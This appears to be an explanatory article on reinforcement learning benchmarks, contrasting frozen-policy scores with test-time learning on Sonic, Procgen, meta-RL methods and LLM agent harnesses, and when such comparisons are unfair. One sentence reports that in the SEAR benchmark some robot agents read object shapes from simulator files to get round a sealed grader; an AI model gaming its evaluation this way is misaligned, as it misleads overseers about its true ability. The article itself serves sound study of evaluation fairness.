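# Test-time learning versus frozen-policy evaluation: when adapting on the test environment makes a generalisation benchmark unfair

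## What a frozen score and a learning score measure

A generalisation benchmark tests how well an artificial agent performs in environments it did not meet in training. Some evaluators freeze the agent after training, while others let it learn from the test environment before or during scoring. People report both kinds of score as performance on unseen environments, but they measure different things.

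### Agents, environments and held-out tests

An environment is whatever the agent acts in, such as a video game, a simulated kitchen or a software repository. At each step the agent observes at least part of the environment, chooses an action, and receives a reward, which is a number measuring how well it is doing. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as one attempt at a game level. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In most modern systems the policy is a neural network, and its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that adjusts these weights by trial and error to raise the expected reward.

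Researchers long trained and tested their agents on the same environment. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) link this practice to policies that scored well but did badly when the environment changed slightly, and often failed from a new random starting position. An agent that trains repeatedly on one level can memorise a sequence of moves, and its score on that level won't distinguish memorisation from skill. The remedy is to split the environments into a training set and a test set, and to keep the agent away from the test set until the final evaluation. In Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games, a random seed determines each level. The standard procedure is to train an agent on 200 levels and then test it on the full range of levels the generator can produce.

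Held-out levels test generalisation only while they are unfamiliar to the agent. Researchers often report a generalisation gap, the training score minus the test score, and Kirk and colleagues point out that this gap is always zero when the training and test levels are identical. An agent that practises on the test levels moves towards that case, so its gap shrinks. The gap alone then no longer shows whether the agent learned something general or merely enlarged its training set.

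### What freezing rules out

A frozen policy is an agent whose weights and stored experience are fixed before the test and which carries nothing from one test episode to the next. Test-time learning is any lasting change that the test causes in the agent, wherever it is stored.

"Lasting" matters here, because every competent agent responds to what it sees. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics, use the example of a robot putting down a mug. New camera images revise the robot's estimate of where things stand, and so change its next movement, without touching its weights. If the robot also keeps a record of a missed grasp and consults it on the next job, it has learned. Kirk and colleagues draw their line in the same region. They forbid training on the test environments or taking data from them in advance, but they allow a policy to adapt within a single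 episode, since the score they care about is the reward from one episode. This makes the boundary depend on what the designers of a benchmark choose to count as an episode. Ten one-minute games and one ten-minute game may offer the same experience, and only in the longer game may a frozen policy use what it found in the first minute. (Seen from far enough away, a learning agent is itself a fixed rule from histories to actions.)

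Both kinds of score are useful. Kirk and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is often too unsafe and needs too much data to run from scratch in the real world, so a deployed agent has to be reasonably good on arrival even if it will go on learning. They add that an expensive audit of a policy would probably need repeating after every update. But an agent cannot learn some things before it is deployed. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot cook arriving in a new home. The robot cannot learn from other kitchens which cupboard holds the pots, so it should find them once it arrives and remember where they are.

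### Where an agent can keep what it learns

An agent can store what it learns about a new environment in its weights. It does this in MAML, one of the two standard methods that Beck and colleagues describe. The agent collects some experience in the new environment and then takes a gradient step, a small change to the weights that is estimated from that experience to increase reward. The other method, RL², doesn't change the weights. Its network is recurrent, so it passes a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next, even across episodes. The hidden state stores whatever the agent has found out about the environment. If an evaluator resets it between episodes, the same network with the same weights becomes a frozen policy.

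*Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026) describes a design between these two. All the network weights stay fixed at test time, but gradient descent adjusts one internal vector that summarises how the current environment responds to the agent's actions.

Agents built on large language models can store what they learn in more places. One is the context, the text that the model reads before it acts. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) replays an agent's earlier attempts to it as past conversations. Another is an external memory of notes or records, from which the agent retrieves what seems relevant. The harness is broader. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as everything wrapped around the model: the system prompt, the accumulated memory, the libraries of skills and the control code. Meta-Harness,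 one of the methods tested in that paper, can rewrite its own control code between tasks.

An agent with frozen weights can still change its policy through what it stores in memory, so "frozen weights" is a much weaker description than "frozen policy". In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with fixed weights and an external memory received verdicts and corrections on its past work. With Mistral Large as the underlying model, it succeeded on a single attempt 2.6 times as often as a version that could only search a fixed document store.

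### Three scores from one learning curve

When an agent plays K episodes in a new environment, let V_0 be its expected reward in the first episode and V_k its expected reward in an episode after k episodes of experience there. V_0 is the zero-shot score, V_k for some small, stated k is a few-shot score, and the running average over all K episodes is (1/K) × (V_0 + V_1 + … + V_(K−1)). These scores differ for a learning agent, so a benchmark needs to specify which one it reports, which is unnecessary for a frozen policy because they are all equal.

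Take two agents and five episodes, with success rates in per cent:

| | V_0 | V_1 | V_2 | V_3 | V_4 | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Agent B | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 60 |

A scores 20 points higher than B on the first episode and 20 points lower on the last, and their averages are equal. The averages are equal only because the test stops at five episodes. Over three episodes, B averages 50 and loses. If B levels off at 80 and the test runs for ten episodes, B averages 70 and wins. Whoever chooses the score and the length of the test can therefore determine which one wins.

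The distinction dates back at least to *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009), which surveyed methods that carry knowledge from one task to another and listed several ways to measure the benefit. Their "jumpstart" is an improvement in V_0, their "asymptotic performance" is the value V_k reaches after long practice, and their "total reward" is the running average multiplied by K. Taylor and Stone doubted that a single ranking of methods was possible, since a method may do better than others on some measures and worse on others.

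In a recent study, Chen and colleagues put language-model agents through a stream of tasks and at intervals tested a frozen copy of each agent on separate tasks. In one stream, the agents first had to ask users for missing details, and later lost marks for asking needlessly. At the end, Meta-Harness had gained 4.8 points over its starting state and GEPA, a method that rewrites part of the system prompt, had gained 4.5. Averaged over the two checkpoints, GEPA led 6.4 to 4.5. With 50 test tasks in each of the two groups, a final difference of 0.3 points is too small to mean much, so it is safer to read the result as a tie at the end, with an earlier advantage for GEPA that the final scores alone would not show.

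In one simple setting, the best agent for one score provably cannot also be the best for the others. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, studied a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payoffs, plays n rounds, and then recommends one machine. The gambler's cumulative regret is the total shortfall, over all n rounds, from always playing the best machine. The simple regret is the shortfall of the final recommendation. Their main theorem is that the tighter the guarantee on cumulative regret, the larger the simple regret the gambler must risk. The best strategies for cumulative regret let it grow only as the logarithm of n, but their simple regret falls no faster than a power of n. Playing every machine equally often wastes many rounds, yet reduces the simple regret exponentially fast. This is because a gambler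 trying to keep cumulative regret low soon stops sampling the machines that look poor, and so stays less certain that they are poor. The result concerns large n. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz also show that for small or moderate n, strategies built for low cumulative regret can still give the better recommendation.

The right score depends on whether results during learning matter. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, every patient counts, so the score should include how patients fare while the trial is still finding the best treatment. A cosmetics firm that tests several formulas for a cream cares about the one it finally sells, so the score should measure only that formula.

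### When a comparison is unfair

Neither kind of score is wrong in itself, so whether a comparison is fair depends on the claim it is meant to support. A comparison is unfair when the difference in scores could come from access to the test rather than from the claimed ability. Suppose B's developers report 80 against A's 60 and conclude that B copes better with unfamiliar environments. This comparison is unfair because B had already practised in the test environment for four episodes. The same scores would support the claim that B overtakes A after four episodes of practice, provided A had the same four episodes to use as it could. The burden of proof is on whoever reports the scores. A critic only has to show that access to the test could explain the difference, not that it did.

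Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*, apply a similar standard to agents that enter data-science competitions. They call it leakage when an agent has information about its target task that a genuinely new task would not offer, such as the winning solution. Learning from a sequence of earlier competitions is not leakage by itself, they argue, because human practitioners gain experience the same way. But the order of the competitions matters. A gold-medal entry in the second edition of one mathematics competition on their list reused code from the winner of the first, so an agent that studied the second edition before attempting the first would have seen part of the answer. Such concerns were among the reasons the leaderboard of MLE-bench, a widely used benchmark of data-science competitions, stopped taking new submissions.

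Asking five questions reveals most of these problems: what in the agent may change, what it learns from, whether practice counts against it, whether it is scored on separate material from what it learned from, and whether the agent it is compared with had the same data and computation.

An evaluation protocol must specify what may change in every place the agent stores information, because resetting the weights but not the working directory leaves the agent only partly reset. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gives a usable specification. In its stateless runs, each task starts with a new session and a clean workspace, and no transcript, file, code or execution state survives from earlier tasks.

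The information an agent learns from can range from bare observations, through rewards, to worked solutions. Mirtaheri and colleagues let agents learn only from their own attempts and the environment's feedback, without demonstrations or a stronger model as a teacher. That feedback may still be very informative, since it can include the number of software tests an attempt passed. Robots in simulation can also cheat by reading facts about the scene that no real sensor would supply. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) sealed off the grading program for this reason in *SEAR*, a benchmark for robot agents that improve themselves, but some agents still found object shapes in the simulator's files.

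When an agent may explore freely before scoring begins, its mistakes during that practice don't lower its score. Beck and colleagues call the number of these unscored episodes the "shot"; with a shot of zero, mistakes affect the score from the first step. Unscored practice encourages an agent to take risks that it would avoid if they lowered its score. But it still uses up an adaptation budget, meaning the episodes, steps, examples, feedback and computation that an agent may use on the test environment. A score after practice means little unless the evaluators state that budget.

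Evaluators have two main ways to avoid scoring an agent on tasks it has already learned from. The first is to freeze the agent before scoring it. *CoAdapt-GUI* (2026), which studies agents that operate unfamiliar applications, divides the tasks into an adaptation set and an evaluation set (called the support set and query set elsewhere) and freezes the agent before the evaluation. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) does the same at several points in a stream of tasks, switching off all updates to memory and skills. The second is test-then-learn scoring, used by Mirtaheri and colleagues, in which the agent's first attempts at each task are scored before it may learn from them.

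The resources given to the comparison agent matter because repetition alone can look like learning. An agent that solves a task 30% of the time and learns nothing will still solve it at least once in five independent attempts 83% of the time. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) therefore compares an adapting agent with one that retries equally often while its memory stays frozen. Wang and colleagues compared one long session with the best of three fresh attempts, each given a third of the time. On their hardest simulated tasks, two of the five language models did slightly better with three short attempts, by 1.6 and 2.8 points. The other three did worse by between 5 and 24 points, partly because their short attempts often ended before they had submitted any program.

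A fair comparison has to match more than the number of attempts. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) also holds the underlying model, the tools, the memory size and the number of practice episodes equal, and reports methods that need extra training data in a separate table. For an agent that learns across tasks, the closest comparison is a stateless baseline, which is the same agent on the same tasks with everything it learned erased after each one. *No Reset* (2026) subtracts this baseline's score from the score of an agent whose state persists, and the difference can be negative. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) found that accumulated state often hurt performance, because agents generalised wrongly from earlier tasks or kept relying on outdated beliefs.

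## The Sonic and Procgen game benchmarks: practice on the test level allowed or forbidden

When researchers train and test an agent on the same game, the score can reflect both the agent's memory of the game and its designer's knowledge of it. OpenAI's *The generalization challenge* compares this practice to testing on the training set in ordinary machine learning. *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) focuses on the designer, who can use a simulator to try out learning rates and starting values until almost nothing about the environment is uncertain. Its extreme example is Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car has to reach a hilltop. An algorithm that follows the known best policy from its first step will beat every algorithm that has to learn that policy.

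As a remedy, Whiteson and colleagues proposed scoring agents on several environments sampled from a distribution. In the open version, the designer knows the distribution but not which environments the test will contain. In the secret version, the designer sees only a fixed set of practice environments, and a neutral third party runs the test. They thought the secret version gave better protection but was practical mainly for one-off competitions.

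They tested the idea on randomised variants of Mountain Car and two similar tasks, each of which distorted the agent's observations differently. One agent worked out the range of the observations as it ran, a second used one fixed range wide enough for every variant, and a third was given the correct range in advance. On 100 new environments, the first agent did far better than the second and about as well as the third. If there had been only one test environment, the designers could have set the right range by hand, and the first agent's ability to adjust would have given it no advantage.

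All of these agents kept learning during the test, for 70,000 timesteps in each environment, so sampling the test environments didn't originally require freezing the agent. Whiteson and colleagues wanted the score to reflect the agent's own learning but not the designer's knowledge of particular environments. Two benchmarks that the AI company OpenAI released in 2018 took opposite positions on whether the agent could learn during the test.

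### Sonic: a million timesteps on each test level

Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018), in *Gotta Learn Fast*, built a benchmark from 58 levels of three *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, in which a character runs and jumps through an obstacle course. They held out 11 levels for testing. The games group levels with a common look into zones, and each test level shares its zone with training levels, so the test levels contain mostly familiar objects in unfamiliar layouts.

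An agent may train on the other 47 levels for any length of time. It then gets one million timesteps on each test level, about 18 hours of play, and may not carry anything from one test level to another. An episode ends when the character dies, finishes the level, or reaches 4,500 timesteps, which is about five minutes. The agent earns up to 9,000 points for distance covered and up to 1,000 more for speed. The score for a level is the average reward over every episode in the million timesteps, so mistakes made while learning lower the score.

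The limit on practice makes earlier training matter, because with unlimited time an agent could learn each test level from scratch. Nichol and colleagues wanted a test that was easier than zero-shot play but harder than one with unlimited practice. They chose a limit of a million timesteps because existing algorithms could make some progress in that time.

Every episode counts equally, whatever its length, so early deaths weigh heavily on the score. Suppose an agent dies every 200 timesteps for its first 100,000 timesteps, then every 1,800 for the remaining 900,000. Each phase contributes 500 episodes, so the first tenth of the practice determines half the score.

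Nichol and colleagues tested two standard learning algorithms, PPO and Rainbow, with and without earlier training. In the "joint" versions, one network first trained on all 47 training levels and then continued training on each test level separately.

| Player | Earlier training on other levels | Average over all practice | At the end of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | none | 1,489 | 1,755 |
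| JERK | none | 1,904 | 2,307 |
| Rainbow | none | 2,749 | 3,706 |
| Joint Rainbow | 47 levels | 2,969 | 3,704 |
| Joint PPO | 47 levels | 3,128 | 3,926 |
| Humans | two hours | 7,438 | – |

Earlier training doubled PPO's score. It raised Rainbow's average by only 221 points, and by the end of practice Rainbow scored about the same with or without it. With three runs per algorithm, part of that gain may be noise. If the gain is real, earlier training gave Rainbow a head start, which raised its average over all practice but not its final score.

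JERK is a short script that doesn't use the screen image. It runs right, jumps at random, backs up when it gets stuck, and increasingly replays the button presses that have earned the most reward. The benchmark adds small random delays to those presses to defeat scripted solutions, but JERK beat a PPO agent with no earlier training. Nichol and colleagues acknowledged that mastering a Sonic level involves some memorisation, and that an algorithm that memorises quickly may not do well on other tasks.

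They also tested the joint PPO network at intervals during its earlier training, both before and after practice on the test levels. Its zero-shot score hardly rose after the first few million timesteps, but its score after practice kept improving until about 50 million. For most of that period, training made the network a better starting point for learning a new level but hardly improved its play without practice, so a frozen test would have missed most of the improvement.

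The human score comes from four people who played each test level for one hour. The algorithms had 18 hours, which gave them far more time to make up for early mistakes. The difference in playing time favoured the algorithms, so it cannot explain why the humans won.

### The Retro Contest

OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) opened the benchmark to outside teams for two months. Contestants could train on any data or games they liked, and their agents then had a million timesteps on each unseen, specially made level. The public leaderboard used five such levels. Teams saw their scores and videos of their agents, and submitted about 20 times on average, so they could tune their agents to those five levels. OpenAI therefore tested the ten leading entries on 11 new levels, which is close to the secret procedure of 2011, and found that the ranking changed only a little.

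The winning team, Dharmaraja, scored 4,692 with an extended version of joint PPO. OpenAI's joint PPO scored 4,070 on the same levels. The runner-up, a team called mistake, scored 4,446 with a modified Rainbow that started from scratch on every test level. The team had found that joint training made the agent worse. The third-place agent, which scored 4,430, had trained beforehand on extra Sonic levels from two other game systems.

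A margin of 16 points is too small to separate second place from third. OpenAI had announced the contest as a measure of how well an algorithm generalises from previous experience, yet an agent whose network had no previous experience did as well as one with a great deal. The agent without experience started well below the other two and caught up during practice. Earlier levels could have influenced it only through the settings its designers had chosen, which is the kind of influence that worried Whiteson and colleagues. A high score in the contest is good evidence of fast learning on a Sonic level, but much weaker evidence that the agent transferred anything from other levels.

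### CoinRun and Procgen: only the first attempt counts

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) took the Sonic benchmark as their most direct inspiration for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, but they did not allow practice on the test levels. In their game, CoinRun, the agent must get past obstacles to collect a coin at the far end of each level. A program generates each level from a seed, so the supply of new levels is practically unlimited. The researchers trained agents on different numbers of levels, then froze the weights and measured how often the agents collected the coin on unseen levels.

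With the better of two network designs, agents trained on 100 levels succeeded 99.4% of the time on those levels and 66.6% of the time on new ones. The figures were 99.2% and 80.3% with 500 training levels, and 97.7% and 95.9% with 4,000. With 16,000, the gap had almost gone. The training scores varied so little across this range that all these agents would have seemed about equal on those scores alone.

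The smallest of these training sets is twice the size of Sonic's. The games are too different for the same thresholds to apply to Sonic, but a frozen test on it might have shown little except that 47 training levels are too few. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, similarly argued that agents struggled to generalise from Sonic's few training levels and that this made progress hard to measure.

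"Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning" introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 procedurally generated games that includes CoinRun. In the harder setting, an agent trains on 500 levels of a game and is scored on its average zero-shot performance on unseen levels. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In some games, the gap at 500 levels was small only because agents did badly on both training and test levels, so the gap should be read alongside the test score.

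Cobbe and colleagues also recreated the older way of testing by training agents on levels in a fixed order, where agents advanced only after completing a level, much as in the Atari games that the field had long used. In most of the games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers then shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

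Freezing the agent makes little difference in Procgen, because the agent has little to learn during a test. Each episode is a single level, and the designers built the games to need hardly any memory. Networks with memory did about as well as those without. In a maze game from the CoinRun paper, by contrast, the agent sees only the squares around it and has to remember where it has been. Its network had a memory it could use within an episode, but after training on 16,000 mazes, the agent solved 99.2% of those and only 87.5% of new ones.

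### An adapting agent beside ordinary ones

In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) tested adapting and ordinary agents on the same six simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart or making a two-legged robot walk. They varied physical properties such as mass, length and friction. The ordinary agents used the algorithms A2C and PPO, and the adapting agents combined each of these with RL², the recurrent method described earlier. The RL² agents played two episodes in each environment and kept their hidden state from the first to the second.

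Only the second episode counted towards RL²'s score. Packer and colleagues considered this fair because an agent with no memory of earlier episodes should do equally well in either. That is true of the ordinary agents, but RL²'s score is V_1, so the comparison shows which agent is better after one unscored practice episode, not which is better in the first episode. Without a score for that first episode, the results also don't show how much RL² adapted.

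RL² still succeeded less often than A2C. In environments from the same range as those in training, A2C succeeded 72% of the time with a recurrent network and 77% with a simpler one, while RL² built on A2C succeeded 46% of the time. Outside the training range, the two versions of A2C succeeded 61% and 64% of the time, and RL² 34%. The practice episode favoured RL², so it cannot explain RL²'s lower success rates.

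A better explanation is that RL² had hardly learned the tasks. Even when training and testing used one unchanging environment, it succeeded only 46% of the time, against 81% for A2C with a recurrent network. Its average success rate within the training range fell from 65% with one episode per environment to 41% with five. Packer and colleagues suspected that longer sequences were harder to train on. The exception was Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum. Success there rose from 20% with one episode to 58% with two and 70% with five, though ordinary A2C reached 73%.

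Packer and colleagues concluded that ordinary algorithms generalised better than specialised ones. An exception was EPOpt, a method that concentrates training on the hardest environments, which reached 85% when combined with PPO but only 8% with A2C. On test-time learning, they showed only that RL² was difficult to train with 15,000 episodes. Their result does not establish how much adaptation would help an agent that had learned to adapt.

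### Where the zero-shot survey draws its line

Kirk and colleagues' rule lets a policy adapt during an episode but not from one episode to the next. Procgen meets this rule. Sonic doesn't, because its agents keep training on a test level for hundreds of episodes. The two-episode score for RL² doesn't meet it either, although RL² never changes its weights at test time. RL² would meet the rule if it had only one episode per environment, as in one of Packer and colleagues' variants.

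Kirk and colleagues chose this line to limit the scope of their survey and don't present learning on the test environment as a mistake. They expect that real deployments will often allow some data or training from the new environment, and they recommend more research on fast online adaptation. They also warn that an agent that does well when it first enters a new environment may not be the one that learns best afterwards.

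They also criticise Procgen. A single seed sets the layout, colours and enemies together, so researchers cannot vary one and hold the others fixed. When an agent fails on a new level, researchers cannot tell from its score which kind of novelty was responsible. They recommend environments that combine random generation with features researchers can control directly.

### What each rule rewards

A million Sonic timesteps contain at least 222 episodes, since none lasts longer than 4,500, so the first episode counts for at most 1/222 of the score for a level. Raising its score from zero to perfect would add no more than 45 points out of 10,000. Playing well in the first episode matters only if the agent keeps playing well or learns from it. The scoring rule rewards efficient exploration and quick learning, including quick memorisation of one layout.

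Under the Procgen rule, an agent gets no credit for being able to master a level on its second attempt. The rule rewards training methods that prevent memorisation. In Cobbe and colleagues' CoinRun experiments, masking random patches of the image, penalising large weights and forcing occasional random actions all improved performance on new levels. Reinforcement learning researchers had rarely used such methods, presumably because they have no visible benefit when the training and test levels are the same.

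The two kinds of score therefore support different claims. Joint PPO's score of 3,128 is its average over 18 hours of practice on a new Sonic level, a little under a third of the maximum. The 80.3% on CoinRun means that an agent trained on 500 levels will collect the coin at the first attempt on about four in five new levels. Ranking a Sonic agent that has practised on the test level against a frozen one would be an unfair test of how well they cope with unfamiliar levels. Nichol and colleagues avoid this problem by plotting two labelled curves for joint PPO, which show the same network on the same levels with and without practice.

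The scores are out of date, since they describe the algorithms and small networks of 2018 and 2019, but both rules on practice are still in use. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, trained agents on generated laser-tag arenas and racing tracks, then tested them on human-designed arenas and Formula 1 circuits that they had not seen in training. The thesis also reports zero-shot transfer in another game environment, as Procgen would require. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*, held in 2025, is closer to Sonic. It used three private games to test how well agents explore, learn and adapt in a new environment. The full ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, like Sonic, counts exploration against the score.

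## Meta-reinforcement learning: practice episodes before the scored ones

PPO and Rainbow, the algorithms OpenAI tested on Sonic, are general-purpose and were not designed to learn a new level quickly. Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent to learn new tasks quickly. During training, the agent practices briefly on each of many tasks, and the training process adjusts it so that the same amount of practice will help it more on the next task. A task here means an environment together with a reward, so two tasks can have the same robot and table and differ only in where the robot should put a block.

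In meta-reinforcement learning, an inner loop turns experience of one task into a policy. An outer loop runs across tasks, only during training, and improves the inner loop. According to Beck and colleagues, the agent learns a new task from less experience, but training it takes much more data, and the learned inner loop may work badly on tasks unlike the training tasks. At test time only the inner loop still runs, so forbidding practice on the test task would prevent the agent from using the ability that training was meant to produce.

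### MAML: new weights for each task

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced MAML, which searches for good starting weights, θ. One round of its training has four steps:

1. Sample several tasks and play K episodes of each with the weights θ.
2. For each task i, use those episodes to estimate the gradient of the expected reward J_i, and take a small step: θ_i′ = θ + α∇J_i(θ), where α sets the size of the step.
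3. Play fresh episodes of each task with its own new weights, θ_i′.
4. Adjust θ to raise the reward in the fresh episodes, summed over the tasks: θ ← θ + β∇_θ Σ J_i(θ_i′), where β is another step size.

Ordinary training would raise J_i(θ), the reward before any adaptation. MAML's outer loop instead optimises the reward after a gradient step on the weights, so its zero-shot score can be poor without counting as a failure. On a test task, the agent practises and takes the gradient step, and the evaluator then scores it only on fresh episodes.

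Finn and colleagues tested MAML on simulated robots, including a four-legged "ant", that had to run in a certain direction or at a certain speed. The robots could learn the required direction or speed only from the reward. Each gradient step used 20 episodes of 200 timesteps, or 40 episodes when the ant had to find its direction. MAML adapted well after one step and improved with more. It did much better than ordinary pretraining on all the tasks followed by fine-tuning on the new one. In some cases, ordinary pretraining was worse than starting from random weights. A likely reason is that the same observation required running forwards in one task and backwards in another.

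### RL²: fixed weights and a running memory

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) uses a recurrent network whose weights do not change during the test. At every timestep, the network receives the current observation, its last action, the reward for that action, and a flag that shows whether the episode has ended. It then updates its hidden state and chooses the next action. The hidden state resets only when the task changes. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) proposed much the same idea.

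During training, RL² uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to adjust the network's weights and raise the total reward over all the episodes of a task. RL² therefore trains for the average score across all episodes, including the first, while MAML trains for the score after practice. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that nobody has to program the exploration, because the network earns more reward in later episodes if it finds out about the task early.

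Duan and colleagues tested this in small random mazes with a hidden target. The agent had two episodes in each maze, with the layout and target unchanged. In 1,000 new mazes, its successful runs averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. It reached the target more than 99% of the time in both, so practice made it faster but no more reliable. When the researchers allowed five episodes, the average rose slightly to between 42 and 44 steps in the last three. The network, which had trained on pairs of episodes, kept most of its gain but did not improve further. These figures come from the best of several training runs, whose results varied greatly.

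### Why frozen weights do not mean frozen behaviour

The maze agent took shorter paths in the second episode without any change to its weights. This is possible because a learning algorithm and the policy it produces can be combined into one function. The learning algorithm maps past experience to a policy, and the policy maps the current observation to a probability for each action. The combined function, π(a | h), gives the probability of action a after the history h, which is everything the agent has experienced so far, including the current observation. This function can stay fixed while the agent learns, because h keeps growing.

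Beck and colleagues make this point about methods such as RL², where the fixed function is the trained network. It applies equally to MAML, where the fixed function consists of the starting weights and the update rule, neither of which changes during the test. The adapted weights θ′ are an intermediate result computed from h, just as the hidden state is in RL². Anyone who calls RL² frozen because its network never changes therefore needs a reason not to call MAML frozen too.

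A frozen policy therefore differs from a learning agent in how much history it may keep. An evaluator freezes an agent by clearing the history h at the start of each episode, which means resetting the hidden state for RL² and restoring the weights to θ for MAML. A rule that bans only weight updates still lets an agent carry experience between episodes in its memory.

Frozen weights are not enough to make a test zero-shot, but whether RL² meets Kirk and colleagues' rule for zero-shot tests depends on what counts as an episode. The rule allows adaptation within an episode, and Beck and colleagues show that all of an agent's episodes on one task can count as a single long episode of a larger problem, in which the identity of the task is hidden. RL² follows the rule on that description. Both descriptions are mathematically valid, so a benchmark should choose between them based on how people will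 use the agent. The first attempt matters for a robot that gets one attempt in each kitchen, while the long series matters for one that will work in the same kitchen for years.

Meta-reinforcement learning methods differ in the data and computation they need to adapt. MAML has to collect whole episodes and then compute gradients before it can update, so a deployed robot would need to carry its training software. RL² can change its behaviour at the next timestep just by running its network. However, MAML's gradient steps can, under certain conditions, learn tasks from outside the training distribution, where RL² may fail.

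MAML and RL² also need rewards from the test task, while an ordinary frozen policy doesn't. A simulator provides rewards automatically, but in a real kitchen someone would have to measure them. Rewards can also reveal the solution to a task. In one of Finn and colleagues' tasks, a point on a plane has to reach a hidden goal, and the reward at each step is minus the squared distance to that goal. Three rewards from points that don't lie on one line are enough to locate the goal, because subtracting one reward from the other two leaves two linear equations for the goal's coordinates. An agent that used this could head straight for the goal early in its first episode, while a policy that received neither the goal nor the rewards could only search for it. Much of the difference between their scores would come from the information each one received.

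### In-context reinforcement learning

The argument has become more important because many recent agents learn only through their history. In in-context reinforcement learning, a pretrained network, often a language model, gets better at a new task as the record of its attempts and rewards grows. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) defines a reinforcement learning algorithm as a mapping from histories to action probabilities, the same definition used in the argument. The paper's language model repeats a task with the full transcript of its earlier episodes in its context. It is scored on its regret across all the episodes, so mistakes during practice count.

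*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes that the pretrained weights must enable a learning process that runs whenever the network processes its context. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) rules out one alternative, that the network only recalls answers from pretraining. It cites an experiment in which agents improved on new slot-machine problems where the best machines were the opposite of those in pretraining.

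Even so, an agent that improves as its history grows may not be learning from the rewards in it. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) examines the most direct method, which pastes each earlier attempt and its reward into the context without summarising them. It concludes that this is closer to ordinary in-context learning, where a model follows the examples in its prompt, than to reinforcement learning. An agent that mostly imitates its earlier attempts may depend heavily on how good they were, which affects what an evaluator should report. A simple check would be to shuffle the rewards in the record. If the score hardly falls, the agent was making little use of them.

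### Meta-World: ten episodes of free practice

Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) objected in *Meta-World* that researchers were testing meta-reinforcement learning on very narrow families of tasks, such as running at different speeds. An agent that has only practised running cannot be expected to open a door. Their benchmark has 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. Agents train on ten tasks in the ML10 version and 45 in ML45, and both versions test them on five others. The positions of objects and goals vary, and the agent has to work out from experience which task it faces.

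| Success rate (%) | ML10, training tasks | ML10, test tasks | ML45, training tasks | ML45, test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 44.4 | 31.6 | 40.7 | 39.9 |
| RL² | 86.9 | 35.8 | 70.0 | 33.3 |

RL² did far better than MAML on the training tasks but lost most of that advantage on new ones, as the trade-off between the two methods would suggest. The test scores do not establish which method is better. With five test tasks, each task is worth 20 points, so RL²'s lead on ML10 is only about a fifth of a task. The scores are also averages of maximum success rates, and taking the maximum of noisy measurements overstates performance.

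*Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) revises the Meta-World benchmark. In its meta-reinforcement learning tests, an agent gets ten unscored practice episodes and then three scored episodes for each goal location. The score therefore measures few-shot performance, and a good first attempt earns no credit.

The main reason for the revision was that new reward functions (V2) had overwritten the original ones (V1) without documentation. In a pick-and-place task, the V1 reward rises to about 1,200 per timestep, while V2 rewards never exceed 10. Researchers kept copying older scores into their tables and comparing them with new ones. McLean and colleagues reran several methods with both sets of rewards. Three of these methods, SM, PaCo and MOORE, are multi-task methods, which the benchmark scores on their training tasks (ten in MT10 and 50 in MT50).

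| Success rate (%) | SM | PaCo | MOORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT10, as published | 71.8 | 85.4 | 88.7 |
| MT10, rerun with V1 | 71.4 | 26.2 | 61.4 |
| MT10, rerun with V2 | 84.9 | 73.6 | 83.2 |
| MT50, as published | 61.0 | 57.3 | 72.9 |
| MT50, rerun with V1 | 60.6 | 18.6 | 61.2 |
| MT50, rerun with V2 | 65.8 | 58.4 | 65.3 |

In the published comparison on MT10, SM came last, 16.9 points behind MOORE. In the reruns, it came first with both the old rewards (V1) and the new ones (V2). Its lead over MOORE with V2 is only 1.7 points, so it is safer to conclude that MOORE's published advantage disappears than that SM is better. SM's published score almost matches its V1 rerun, which suggests that the original table compared SM trained on V1 with MOORE trained on V2.

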